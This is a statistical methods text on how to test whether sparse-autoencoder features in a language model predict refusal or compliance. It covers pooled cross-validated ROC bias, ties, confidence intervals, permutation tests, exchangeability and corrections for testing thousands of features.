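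Leaving out one trial at a time gives the clearest case. Suppose there are 20 refusals and 20 compliances, and the features carry no information, so the classifier scores each held-out trial by the share of refusals in its training set. When the held-out trial is a refusal, 19 of the 39 training trials are refusals, and the score is 0.487. When it is a compliance, 20 of the 39 are refusals, and the score is 0.513. Every refusal therefore scores lower than every compliance, and the pooled area is 0 when it should be 0.5.

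Larger folds weaken the effect without removing it. A fold that happens to contain many refusals leaves few for training, so its trials are scored too low and its refusals rank below compliances in other folds. Parker and colleagues simulated 30 samples with no signal and found pooled areas below 0.3 with ten folds. Keeping the mix of classes as similar as possible across folds removed most of the bias, but some remained because three samples per fold cannot split evenly between two classes. The bias shrinks as the features become more informative, so it is worst for the weak signals that borderline trials are likely to give.

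Mozaffari and Nadi (2026), in *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles*, guard against this bias when they classify eye-movement recordings. They give every fold a similar mix of classes, and their main measure compares only pairs of trials from the same fold. One classifier produces all the scores within a fold, so a shift that affects the whole fold cannot change the order of those scores.

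Comparing pairs within folds is the simplest repair, but it yields few pairs when folds are small. A fold of three trials contains at most two refusal-compliance pairs, and a fold with only one kind of choice contains none. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) states that averages over folds have high variance in small data sets, and describes an alternative called leave-pair-out cross-validation. The researcher holds out one refusal and one compliance, trains on the rest, checks which one scores higher, and repeats this for every possible pair. With 20 refusals and 20 compliances, this takes 400 training runs, which is feasible for a linear classifier. Every training set contains 19 of each, so the class shares never vary.

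Parker and colleagues propose another repair, which keeps ordinary folds but deletes a few random trials from the training sets so that each class has the same number of trials in every set. They also recommend running the whole procedure many times on shuffled labels. If the average area across those runs differs clearly from 0.5, some bias remains.

Pooling is still in use. *Reference Manual of MEDiml* (2026), which documents a tool for analysing medical images, describes pooling predictions from ten folds into a single curve and then comparing models with a DeLong test. The manual recommends this for small data sets, where the bias from pooling tends to be largest. The DeLong test also assumes that the scores come from one fixed classifier, so it does not account for differences between the ten classifiers trained across the folds.

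None of this affects the area of a single feature with a fixed direction, which needs no training and therefore no folds.

### Features that are silent on most trials

The calculations so far assume that ties are rare, as they are for a neuron with continuous activations. An SAE feature is zero on most inputs, and the resulting ties keep its ROC area close to 0.5 even when it perfectly predicts the choice on the trials where it activates.

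Suppose a feature is active on a share *a* of the refusals and a share *b* of the compliances, and let *A*⁺ be its area among the trials where it is active. Adding up the four combinations of active and silent gives

area = ½ + ½(*a* − *b*) + *ab*(*A*⁺ − ½)

A feature that activates on two of 20 refusals and on none of 20 compliances has an ROC area of 0.55. The model refused every time the feature was active, yet the area is no higher than that of a dense neuron with a slight tendency to fire more on refusals.

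Ties also reduce the scatter. If *t* of *K* trials are tied at zero and no others are tied, the variance for an unrelated feature shrinks by the factor

1 − (*t*³ − *t*)/(*K*³ − *K*)

For the feature above, with 38 of 40 trials tied, the standard error falls from 0.092 to 0.035. An area of 0.55 is then 1.4 standard errors from chance, compared with 0.5 standard errors for a dense feature. This is still weak evidence because two activations would both fall on refusals about a quarter of the time by luck.

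A ranking by ROC area therefore favours dense features. With 20 trials of each choice, a feature must activate on at least 15 trials to reach an area of 0.87, so the sparse features in an SAE cannot produce the extreme values in the last column of the earlier table. The ranking may also give a low place to a sparse feature that matters a great deal on a few prompts. Dividing each area's distance from 0.5 by its standard error makes features more comparable, although the normal approximation is poor for a feature with only two or three activations.

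The ROC area also depends on how the code handles ties. Rank-based software has to give tied trials the average of the ranks they occupy, as Tasche (2009) notes in *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves when the number of defaults is small*. The counting formulas in Purushothaman and Casagrande give a full point whenever the second value is at least as large as the first. This makes no difference for continuous data, but a feature that is inactive on every trial would get an area of 1, or 0 if the formula counted only strict inequalities.

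Ties can also come from coarse measurement. Hanley and McNeil analysed 109 brain scans that one reader had rated on a five-point scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. Pair counting gave an area of 0.893, whereas a smooth curve fitted to the same ratings gave 0.911. The reader presumably had finer impressions than five categories could express. An SAE's zeros may hide similar differences, because many SAEs set any value below a cut-off to zero. A researcher could use the values from before the cut-off, which rarely tie, but those values describe how close the feature came to activating, which is a different quantity from the one the SAE uses to reconstruct the activations.

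### Confidence intervals

The null standard error is enough to test whether an area differs from 0.5. A confidence interval for the true area needs a standard error that is also valid when the area is not 0.5, and that standard error depends on the shape of the feature's distribution as well as on the area. *Bounds for the Variance of the Mann-Whitney Statistic* (Birnbaum and Klose, 1957) gives the range of possible variances for a given area.

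Hanley and McNeil use the formula

variance = [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*n*₁ − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n*₀ − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)]/(*n*₁*n*₀)

*A* is the area, *Q*₁ is the probability that two random refusals both have higher values than a random compliance, and *Q*₂ is the probability that a random refusal has a higher value than two random compliances. *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ can be estimated from the data, but a common shortcut sets *Q*₁ = *A*/(2 − *A*) and *Q*₂ = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*), which is exact for exponential distributions and gives the null variance at *A* = 0.5. The shortcut needs only the area and the two group sizes, but it ignores ties. For the sparse feature with an area of 0.55, it gives a standard error of 0.092, more than two and a half times the correct value.

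DeLong's method works from the individual trials. For each refusal, it takes the share of compliances with lower values, and for each compliance, the share of refusals with higher values (ties again count as half). The variance of the area is

*S*₁/*n*₁ + *S*₀/*n*₀

where *S*₁ and *S*₀ are the sample variances of these two sets of shares. In the ten-trial example, the shares for the refusals are 0.2, 0.6, 0.8, 0.8 and 1, and the compliances happen to have the same five values. Each set has a variance of 0.092, so the standard error is 0.19. The method adapts to ties, and for the sparse feature it gives 0.034.

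The bootstrap gives a confidence interval for the area without a variance formula. The researcher draws new sets of refusals and compliances from the observed ones, with replacement, and computes the area for each of perhaps a thousand such draws. The interval is based on the spread of those areas.

For the ten invented trials, the formula-based 95 percent intervals are:

| Method | Interval around 0.68 |
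|---|---|
| Hanley-McNeil, shortcut | 0.33 to 1.03 |
| DeLong | 0.30 to 1.06 |
| DeLong on the logit scale | 0.27 to 0.92 |

The first two intervals extend past 1, which is impossible for an area. The third method computes an interval for log(*A*/(1 − *A*)) and converts its ends back to the scale of *A*, so the result always stays between 0 and 1.

The logit interval performs better in simulations. Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014), in *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve (AUC)*, measured coverage, or how often a nominal 95 percent interval contains the true area. With 40 trials split evenly and a true area of 0.9, an untransformed Mann-Whitney interval had only 89 percent coverage, and an interval based on Bamber's variance estimator, which Hanley and McNeil adopted, had 88 percent. The logit interval's coverage was 95 to 96 percent across the balanced designs, but slightly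 too low when one group was nine times the size of the other. *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies* (2022) also reported accurate coverage for intervals that combined DeLong's variance with the logit scale, in samples as small as 63 trials.

Bootstrap intervals do worse when one choice is rare. Tasche simulated credit scores for 250 borrowers who repaid and between 5 and 50 who defaulted. The bootstrap intervals were too narrow when there were 20 defaulters or fewer. Intervals based on a normal approximation came closer to 95 percent coverage in the smallest samples but still fell short.

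Part of the reason is that a small group allows few different resamples. Resampling three compliances can produce only ten distinct sets, and one resample in nine consists of the same compliance three times. Ties reduce the variety further, and the 27 refusals in such a table do not compensate for this.

All three methods fail when the feature separates the choices perfectly. The Hanley-McNeil and DeLong variances are then zero, every bootstrap resample also has an area of 1, and the logit is infinite. With five trials of each choice, a feature with a true area of 0.8 would separate them perfectly about one time in ten, so an interval of zero width is wrong. Kottas and colleagues describe a simpler interval that can still be computed at an area of 1, because it includes a correction of 1/(2*n*) for *n* trials. With ten trials it runs from 0.95 to 1, which is still too narrow to be believable.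 Its coverage is also poor when the groups are unequal, falling to 78 percent at a ratio of nine to one.

Simple proportions have a similar problem near their upper limit. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) improves the bootstrap for them by adding one or two invented successes and failures to the data. A similar method for the ROC area might add an invented trial to each group, but it would need its own simulations before use.

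The choice of interval method matters less when the ROC area is modest, as is typical for single features. Feng, Cortese and Baumgartner (2017), in *A comparison of confidence/credible interval methods*, compared 29 methods in small samples and found that they disagreed more as the true area rose and the sample shrank. Methods that assumed the right distribution tended to do best, but a researcher with thousands of differently distributed SAE features is unlikely to choose the right distribution for each. Among the methods that assumed no distribution, one based on the Mann-Whitney statistic was generally the best.

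## Permutation tests with few trials

The permutation test shuffles the choices among the trials. It makes no assumption about the shape of a feature's distribution and remains valid with as few as ten trials, although having so few limits how small the p-value can be.

Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2024), in *Randomization Inference*, trace the idea of a permutation test to an experiment that the statistician Ronald Fisher described in 1935. A colleague claimed to be able to tell whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. Fisher prepared four cups of each kind and presented all eight in random order. Someone who couldn't taste the difference would sort them correctly one time in 70, because there are 70 ways to choose four cups from eight. A perfect score therefore has a p-value of 1/70, or about 0.014.

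### The algorithm

To test whether a feature covaries with the choice, a researcher takes these steps:

1. Compute the ROC area from the real choices and note its distance from 0.5.
2. Shuffle the choices among the trials, leaving the feature values where they are.
3. Recompute the area and its distance from 0.5.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 *m* times, and count the number *b* of shuffles with a distance at least as large as the real one.
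5. Report *p* = (*b* + 1)/(*m* + 1).

This is the two-sided version. If the researcher fixed the direction in advance, *b* counts only the shuffles with an area at least as high as the real one.

For the ten invented trials with an area of 0.68, a computer can try all 252 arrangements of the choices. In 106 of them the area is at least 0.68 or at most 0.32, which gives a p-value of 106/252, or 0.42. (The full list already contains the real arrangement, so there is no need to add one.)

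With 20 refusals and 20 compliances there are about 138 billion possible arrangements, so researchers use a random sample. Britten and colleagues used 2,000 shuffles, and *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* uses 10,000. Sampling adds some noise to the p-value. With 999 shuffles, a p-value that would be 0.05 over all arrangements will usually come out between 0.037 and 0.064. The same shuffles can be used for every feature, which also makes it possible to correct for testing many features by using the largest statistic across features in each shuffle, as in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026).

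Shuffling also corrects for bias in a statistic, because the shuffled values have the same bias as the real one. Ritzwoller and colleagues give an example from basketball. In 1985, Gilovich and colleagues had college players take 100 shots each, and found no reliable sign that players hit more often after a run of hits than after a run of misses. Miller and Sanjurjo later noticed that the difference between these two hit rates is negative on average even when every shot is independent. Comparing the real sequences with shuffled ones removed the bias and reversed the conclusion. But the reversal depended on a single player, whose p-value was 0.0008, and without that player there were too few data to show anything.

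The bias cancels only if every step that used the choices is repeated for each shuffle, including selecting features and tuning a classifier. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) trains classifiers on the internal states of language models and refits them for each of 1,000 shuffles. In one test it also repeats the search for the best regularisation setting, which controls how closely the classifier fits its training data.

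### Why the p-value is never zero

A researcher might estimate the p-value as *b*/*m*, where *b* is the number of the *m* shuffles that match or exceed the real result. This estimate is zero when no shuffle does. Phipson and Smyth (2010) explain why a p-value of zero is wrong in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. If the feature is unrelated to the choice, the real arrangement is just another random one, so its result ranks first among the *m* + 1 results with probability 1/(*m* + 1). Using (*b* + 1)/(*m* + 1) instead counts the real arrangement among the possible ones.

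For a single test, the error is usually small. At a threshold of 0.05, using *b*/*m* raises the false-positive rate to 9.5 percent with 20 shuffles, but only to 5.1 percent with 1,000. The error can be much more serious when many features are tested. Phipson and Smyth consider 30,000 genes, none of them related to the outcome, with 1,000 shuffles for each. About 30 genes will have an estimated p-value of zero, and these will stay significant under any correction for multiple testing. The same mistake with 24,576 features would produce about 25 such results.

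Under the correct formula, a very small p-value requires many shuffles. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible value is 0.001, and reaching 0.000002 takes half a million.

When there are few distinct arrangements, the formula gives slightly too large a p-value, because random shuffles sometimes reproduce the real arrangement. Phipson and Smyth give a one-sided example with five trials in each group and 100 shuffles, none of which matches the real result. The formula gives 0.0099, while the exact value is 0.0080. Trying all 252 arrangements would be better, since it can give a p-value as low as 0.004.

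Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, show that a permutation test is valid if the allowed shuffles form a mathematical group, meaning that performing two allowed shuffles in a row gives another allowed shuffle, and reversing an allowed shuffle is also allowed. All possible reorderings together form a group. "Balanced" shuffles, which put half of the original refusals and half of the original compliances in each new set, do not form a group, and Hemerik and Goeman warn that they produce too many false positives. Some researchers have used only balanced shuffles because a real effect then cancels out of the shuffled data.

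### The smallest p-value that few trials allow

The number of distinct arrangements limits how small the p-value can be, no matter how many shuffles are run. An area of 0 is as far from 0.5 as an area of 1, so for a feature without ties the smallest two-sided p-value is 2 divided by the number of arrangements.

| Refusals | Compliances | Distinct arrangements | Smallest two-sided p | Unrelated features expected to reach it, out of 24,576 |
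|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 70 | 0.029 | 702 |
| 5 | 5 | 252 | 0.008 | 195 |
| 27 | 3 | 4,060 | 0.0005 | 12 |
| 10 | 10 | 184,756 | 0.000011 | 0.3 |

Balance helps a great deal. Twenty evenly split trials have a limit about 45 times lower than thirty trials split 27 to 3.

The possible p-values are also far apart in small samples. With five trials in each group, the four smallest are 0.008, 0.016, 0.032 and 0.056. A feature therefore needs an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.92 to pass a threshold of 0.05, and the actual false-positive rate is 3.2 percent. Because of this coarseness, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* fixes a minimum effect size in advance and treats the permutation test only as supporting evidence.

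### Sparse features have a higher limit

An SAE feature that is silent on most trials has many ties, and swapping the choices of two silent trials doesn't change the test statistic. The earlier feature, for example, was active on two of 20 refusals and none of 20 compliances. If the choices were shuffled at random, both active trials would be refusals with probability 20/40 × 19/39, or 0.24, and both would be compliances with the same probability. These are the most extreme results possible with two active trials, so the two-sided p-value cannot fall below 0.49.

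With *n*₁ refusals and *n*₀ compliances, the probability that *k* active trials are all refusals is

C(*n*₁, *k*)/C(*n*₁ + *n*₀, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. At 20 against 20, doubling this gives the following limits.

| Active trials | Smallest two-sided p |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.047 |
| 6 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 0.0004 |

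A feature active on five trials can just pass the 0.05 threshold, but only if the model makes the same choice on all five. Averaging five active trials out of 40 requires a feature to be active on one prompt in eight, which is a high rate for an SAE feature.

The normal approximation makes these features look more significant than they are. Even with the correction for ties, it gives p-values of 0.15 instead of 0.49 for two active trials, and 0.019 instead of 0.047 for five.

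When the groups are uneven, how easily a permutation test can detect a feature depends on which choice the feature accompanies. Suppose a model refuses on 27 trials and complies on 3. A feature active on only two trials has a one-sided p-value of 0.007 if both are compliances. A feature active only on refusals must be active on at least 19 of the 27 to get a p-value below 0.05. The test can therefore detect sparse features of compliance here, but hardly any sparse features of refusal.

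A researcher can calculate these limits before looking at the choice made in each trial. *Fast and Memory-Efficient Significant Pattern Mining via Permutation Testing* (2015) gives a general formula for the limit when a pattern is either present or absent. *Significant Subgraph Mining with Multiple Testing Correction* (2014) credits the statistician Tarone with the insight that a pattern whose limit is above the significance threshold can never be a false positive. The researcher can leave such features out, which reduces the number of tests to correct for.

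### Exchangeability

The p-value is correct only if, for an unrelated feature, every shuffled arrangement was as likely to occur as the real one, a condition called exchangeability. Ritzwoller and colleagues explain that when this condition holds, the test keeps its false-positive rate at or below the chosen level for any statistic and any sample size. Independent trials from a single source satisfy it, but prompts on different topics may not.

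Suppose a model refused 14 of 20 copyright requests and 6 of 20 hacking requests. A feature that equals 1 for copyright and 0 for hacking has an ROC area of 0.70 for predicting refusal. Shuffling all 40 choices gives a p-value of 0.026, even though the feature only identifies the topic.

Shuffling choices only within strata, here the two topics, fixes this. A shuffle can then swap a refused copyright request's choice only with that of another copyright request, so there are always 14 refusals in one topic and 6 in the other. The topic feature therefore has an area of 0.70 in every shuffle, and its p-value is 1. A feature that also differs between refused and accepted requests on the same topic can still be significant.

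Stratifying reduces the number of arrangements to the product of the numbers for each stratum. Twenty trials in ten matched pairs, each with one refusal and one compliance, have 1,024 arrangements instead of 184,756, so the smallest two-sided p-value rises from 0.000011 to 0.002. A stratum in which every trial has the same choice contributes nothing to the test. *Multi-level block permutation* describes some loss of power from restricted shuffling as unavoidable but likely to be small in large data sets.

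When the model answers each prompt several times, the researcher should keep all the choices for a prompt together and exchange whole sets between prompts. Shuffling the choices individually destroys the similarity between answers to the same prompt, which inflates the false-positive rate as much as using a formula that treats the answers as independent. For a feature measured at the end of the prompt, exchanging whole sets is equivalent to shuffling one value per prompt.

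*Permutation inference for the general linear model* calls these two schemes within-block and whole-block exchangeability. Using the wrong one can make the test useless. For example, shuffling the choices within each prompt never changes the area of an end-of-prompt feature, so its p-value is always 1. The same scheme does suit a feature measured during the answer.

In simulations from *Permutation tests under a rotating sampling plan with clustered data* (2020), standard tests that ignored clusters rejected a true null hypothesis in 9 to 14 percent of cases at a nominal 5 percent level, while permutation tests that moved related observations together came much closer to 5 percent. *Same Evidence, Different Target* applies this principle to language models by changing the labels of all items from one scenario in the same way.

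### When neighbouring trials resemble each other

Exchangeability also fails when both the feature and the outcome drift slowly over a session. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) examined how this affects research on the striatum, a region deep in the brain. Many studies had reported that neurons there represent action values, which are running estimates of the reward from each action. These studies usually relied on a significant correlation between a neuron's firing and the value of exactly one of two actions.

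Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated an animal learning which of two actions brought more reward, in sessions of about 170 trials. They paired its action values with simulated neurons whose firing rates followed a random walk and had nothing to do with the task. The standard analysis classified 42 percent of these neurons as action-value neurons, though slightly under 10 percent were expected by chance. It detected true action-value neurons at the same rate.

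Real recordings gave similar results. When the researchers paired them with unrelated simulated action values, the analysis flagged 36 percent of neurons from a monkey's motor cortex, 23 percent from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats, and 43 percent from the basal ganglia of rats, which include the striatum. Two slowly drifting series often rise or fall together by chance, and hundreds of trials may contain only a few independent changes.

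Doubling the number of blocks (periods with fixed reward probabilities) did not lower the false-positive rate. For random walks, the rate even grows with the length of the series, because the correlation needed for significance shrinks as trials accumulate. Shuffling the firing rates within each block also failed, because it destroyed the drift inside the block and made the shuffled data vary too little.

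Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein proposed comparing each neuron with the action values from other sessions, which leaves the drift in both series intact. About 10 percent of the random-walk neurons passed this test, as expected by chance, compared with 29 percent of the true action-value neurons. In the basal ganglia recordings, now paired with the values from their own sessions, the share of apparent action-value neurons fell from 32 to 3.6 percent.

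The conclusion about the brain is disputed. In *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) reanalysed their own recordings and found more action-value neurons than expected by chance in several areas, including the striatum, even when they compared across sessions. They argue that this comparison may be too strict, because sessions with similar reward schedules have correlated action values. But their simulations confirmed that shuffling within blocks leaves too many false positives.

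A language model that starts every prompt with an empty context has no drift of this kind, because nothing carries over between prompts. The problem returns if the trials are successive turns of one conversation or successive tokens of one answer. The safest solution is to treat each conversation or answer as a single block. If there is only one long series, a researcher can shift the feature values in time relative to the choices instead of shuffling them. *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (2020) uses shifts of up to *N* steps in each direction. With *N* = 99, the unshifted alignment must rank among the top 5 of 199 to be significant at the 5 percent level. The test assumes that the shifted series is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour does not change over time.

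### Equal distributions and an area of 0.5

The null hypothesis of a permutation test is that the feature has the same distribution on refusals as on compliances. The true ROC area is 0.5 if this hypothesis holds, but it can also be 0.5 when the distributions differ. For example, suppose a feature is always close to 1 when the model complies, but is near 0 for half of refusals and near 2 for the other half. A random refusal then has a higher value than a random compliance half the time, so the area is 0.5.

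With 20 trials of each choice, the estimated area for this feature has a standard error of 0.112. Shuffling mixes the two distributions, and the areas it produces have a standard error of only 0.092. As a result, the test finds a significant difference in 11.5 percent of samples. With 3 refusals and 27 compliances, all three refusals lie on the same side of the compliances one time in four, and the p-value is then 0.0005. With 27 refusals and 3 compliances, the test almost never finds a significant difference.

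A significant result here justifies concluding that the distributions differ, but not that the feature tends to be higher on refusals. Chung and Romano (2013), in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests*, warn that such a test can even find a significant positive difference when the true difference is slightly negative.

Their solution is to studentise the statistic, which means dividing it by an estimate of its own standard error. For the ROC area *A*, this gives

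*t* = (*A* − ½)/SE(*A*)

The researcher recomputes both *A* and its standard error (for example, with DeLong's method) in every shuffle, then compares the real value of *t* with the shuffled values. In large samples with a true area of 0.5, *t* has nearly the same distribution in the real data as in the shuffled data, even if the feature is more spread out on one choice than on the other. The test remains exact when the feature has the same distribution on both choices. In the example with 20 trials of each choice, studentising lowers the rejection rate from 11.5 percent to about 4 percent.

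The correction is less reliable in small samples. Chung and Romano simulated one-sided tests of medians, using two normal distributions with equal medians but different spreads. A valid test would reject 5 percent of the time.

| Group sizes | Ordinary permutation test | Studentised test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 10.8% | 8.0% |
| 13 and 21 | 15.2% | 14.6% |
| 101 and 101 | 23.1% | 6.2% |
| 401 and 401 | 22.5% | 5.3% |

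The rates for an ROC area will differ, but very small groups are a problem there too. In the example with three refusals, studentising leaves the p-value at 0.0005 when all three lie on the same side of the compliances, because the DeLong standard error is zero and *t* is infinite. A researcher with so few refusals can claim that the feature's distribution differs between the choices, but needs more refusals to claim that the feature is higher for one choice.

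## Correcting for thousands of features tested at once

A permutation test limits the false-positive rate for one feature at a time. A researcher who tests all 24,576 features of the GPT-2 autoencoder at the 5 percent level can therefore expect up to about 1,230 false positives if no feature is related to the choice. The expected number is lower with few trials because the test can produce only a limited set of p-values, but five refusals and five compliances would still give about 780 if no feature had tied values.

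Correction procedures raise the standard of evidence that each feature must meet. They differ in which error rate they limit and in what they assume about the dependence between features.

### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni procedure divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/24,576, or about 0.000002. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the family-wise error rate stays at or below 5 percent regardless of how the features depend on one another.

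With few trials, this threshold can be lower than the smallest p-value a feature can attain. Ten refusals and ten compliances allow a two-sided p-value of 0.000011 at best, and eleven of each allow 0.0000028. Even a feature that separates the choices perfectly therefore fails until there are twelve of each. (If the researcher fixed the direction in advance, the p-value halves and eleven of each are enough.) For a feature without ties, the requirements are:

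| Refusals and compliances | ROC area needed to pass Bonferroni |
|---|---|
| 11 and 11 | impossible |
| 12 and 12 | 0.993 |
| 15 and 15 | 0.956 |
| 20 and 20 | 0.905 |
| 35 and 35 | 0.82 |
| 100 and 100 | 0.69 |

Holm's procedure is slightly more lenient than the Bonferroni correction and needs no further assumptions. The researcher sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/24,576, the next with 0.05/24,575, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. With so many features the gain is tiny, because the threshold rises by only 0.6 percent after 146 significant features.

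That was how many features passed when Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi applied Holm's procedure to their table of 61 failures and 239 successes. They preferred it to controlling the false discovery rate because they planned to read every significant feature against its description, and a false positive would waste that effort or mislead them.

The study's p-values came from Welch's t-test, which compares two averages using a formula that can be badly wrong for p-values this small. Suppose a feature is active at the same strength on 25 successes and on no failures. Welch's test, with the degrees of freedom the study used, gives a p-value just under 0.000002, which passes the significance threshold. But the probability that 25 active trials would all be successes by luck is 0.0026. Failures are much rarer than successes, so for features active only on failures, the test gives p-values that are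 too large. This error therefore doesn't cast doubt on the study's ten strongest features, which were all more active on failures.

### Controlling the false discovery rate

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the expected share of false positives among the significant features. For *m* features and a target share *q*, their procedure is:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
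2. Find the largest *k* for which the *k*-th p-value is at most *kq*/*m*.
3. Declare the *k* features with the smallest p-values significant.

If *m* features are tested at a p-value threshold of *t*, about *mt* unrelated features pass by chance. When *k* features pass at a threshold of *kq*/*m*, the number expected by chance is about *kq*, or a share *q* of those that pass. For example, if 100 of the 24,576 features have p-values of 0.0002 or less, about five would be expected by chance, so all 100 are significant at a *q* of 5 percent. With 20 trials of each choice, a feature needs an ROC area of about 0.83 to reach that p-value, compared with 0.905 under Bonferroni.

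*The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) describes a trial of a drug for breast cancer patients with bone metastases, which compared 18 outcomes. The trial's abstract presented six results as significant, based on uncorrected p-values below 0.05. Of these six, the Bonferroni correction keeps two and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure keeps four.

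The procedure can also detect features that Bonferroni misses, but only when several have small p-values together. With ten refusals and ten compliances, a feature that separates them perfectly has a p-value 5.3 times the Bonferroni threshold, so at least six such features are needed for any of them to be significant. With five trials of each choice, 3,901 are needed. Six near-copies of one feature would also pass, although they provide little more evidence than one.

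The original proof assumed independent tests. Benjamini and Yekutieli extended it to tests with a form of positive dependence. This form is defined using conditions that, once true, stay true if any test statistic rises, such as "at least ten statistics exceed 3". For each unrelated feature, the probability of every such condition must never fall as that feature's statistic rises. Normally distributed statistics in one-sided tests meet this requirement if the statistics of unrelated features are not negatively correlated with any others.

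SAE features may not meet this requirement. Some SAEs keep only a fixed number of the strongest features on each input, so one feature may be active mainly when another is inactive. Two-sided tests do not guarantee that the requirement is met either.

To allow for any dependence between features, Benjamini and Yekutieli divide *q* by 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/*m*. For 24,576 features this sum is 10.7. With ten trials of each choice, the number of perfectly separating features needed for them to pass rises from six to 57. The correction is probably stricter than most data require. Benjamini and Yekutieli discuss a closely related test in which the same sum appears, and they call the dependence that produces its worst case bizarre and rare in practice. *A discrete modification of the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure* (2016) recovers some of the lost power when the p-values are coarse.

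| Procedure | Error it limits | Dependence allowed | Perfectly separating features needed at 10 against 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni, Holm | Family-wise error rate | Any | Impossible |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | False discovery rate | Independence or positive dependence | 6 |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli | False discovery rate | Any | 57 |

The false discovery rate is an average over repetitions of the whole study, so the proportion of false positives in a particular list of features can be much higher. MIT's *Testing Multiple Hypotheses* gives an extreme case in which every test is the same test of a true null hypothesis. With 24,576 copies of one feature unrelated to the model's choices, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 5 percent finds nothing 95 percent of the time and produces 24,576 false positives the rest of the time, so the false discovery rate is exactly 5 percent. Correlated SAE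 features could cause a milder version of this, with groups of false positives appearing together.

### The maximum statistic

Bonferroni makes no use of the correlations between features, so it is needlessly strict when many of them carry nearly the same information. The maximum-statistic method, which Westfall and Young described in 1993, takes the correlations into account without having to estimate them:

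1. For each feature, compute the distance of the ROC area from 0.5 and divide it by the standard error for an unrelated feature, corrected for ties.
2. Shuffle the choices once, recompute the statistic for all 24,576 features with the same shuffled choices, and record only the largest.
3. Repeat step 2 *M* times.
4. For each feature, count the number *b* of shuffles whose largest statistic is at least as large as the feature's real one. The adjusted p-value is (*b* + 1)/(*M* + 1).

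Features with an adjusted p-value of 0.05 or less are significant at a family-wise error rate of 5 percent. If any unrelated feature exceeds a threshold, the largest statistic exceeds it too, so the distribution of the maximum gives the probability of at least one false positive. Brainder's *Why the maximum statistic?* (2017) explains that the second-largest statistic would not work because its distribution leaves out the chance that a larger value occurs elsewhere.

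Each shuffle must be the same for every feature. Shuffling only the choice column leaves each row of feature values intact, so features that are correlated in the real table stay correlated in the shuffled one. Suppose the 24,576 features were 1,024 unrelated features with 24 copies of each. All 24 copies would have the same statistic in every shuffle, so the maximum would be the largest of only 1,024 values. A feature would then need an uncorrected p-value of about 0.00005, which is 24 times the Bonferroni threshold. Shuffling separately for each feature would lose this advantage because it would treat the copies as independent.

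The method also needs far fewer shuffles than Bonferroni's correction, which requires about half a million to reach its threshold. With 999 shuffles, the adjusted p-value can be as low as 0.001. Each feature's ranks only have to be computed once, so with 40 trials the 999 shuffles take roughly a billion additions, which is little work for an ordinary computer.

With ten trials of each choice and 24,576 independent features without ties, at least one feature would separate the choices perfectly in 23 percent of shuffles. A real feature that separates them perfectly would therefore have an adjusted p-value of 0.23. If the features are correlated enough to behave like fewer than about 4,700 independent ones, the adjusted p-value drops below 0.05 and the feature passes. With a Bonferroni correction across all 24,576 features, no feature could pass at this sample size.

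#### Putting sparse and dense features on one scale

Step 1 divides by the standard error because the ROC areas of sparse features vary less than those of dense ones. If we took the maximum over raw areas, dense features would set the threshold, which is at most about 0.905 with 20 trials of each choice. A feature active on 15 refusals and no compliances has an area of 0.875, so it would miss the threshold even though its p-value of 0.0000008 passes Bonferroni correction. Dividing by the standard error gives this feature a statistic of 4.7, compared with 4.4 for a dense feature with an area of 0.905.

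Dividing by the standard error does not put features on the same scale when the choices are very uneven. With 27 refusals and 3 compliances, a dense feature that separates them perfectly has a statistic of 2.8 and a p-value of 0.0005. A feature active on only two trials, both compliances, has a higher statistic, 4.3, but also a higher p-value, 0.007. If hundreds of features are active on two trials, most shuffles will contain at least one with a statistic of 4.3, and no dense feature can pass. The researcher can avoid this by converting each statistic into the feature's own permutation p-value and recording the smallest p-value in each shuffle. This makes the features comparable but again requires many shuffles, because a few hundred are too few to estimate a small p-value.

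*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* looked for features that distinguish a language model's answers to introspective questions from its answers to practical ones. In each of 200 shuffles, the study recorded the largest raw difference in average activation among some 32,000 features. The feature with the largest real difference was not the one at the top of the study's own ranking, which the paper calls immaterial. The mismatch does not affect the false-positive rate, because the real and shuffled maxima use the same statistic, but it can reduce power, since a feature with small activations would fail however consistently it followed the outcome. The shuffles also moved individual answers, up to 100 of which came from the same prompt, so they did not preserve the similarity between answers to one prompt.

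#### Joint exchangeability and ties

*Power improvements and exact shortcuts for closed permutation maxT testing* (Corradini, Wright and colleagues, 2026) states that the guarantee requires the unrelated features to be exchangeable as a group, even when other features covary with the choice. Features can fail this condition even if each one satisfies its own null hypothesis. Suppose two features each have the same distribution on refusals as on compliances, but they rise together on refusals and move in opposite directions on compliances. Shuffling the choices changes their joint behaviour, so the shuffled maximum may have the wrong distribution.

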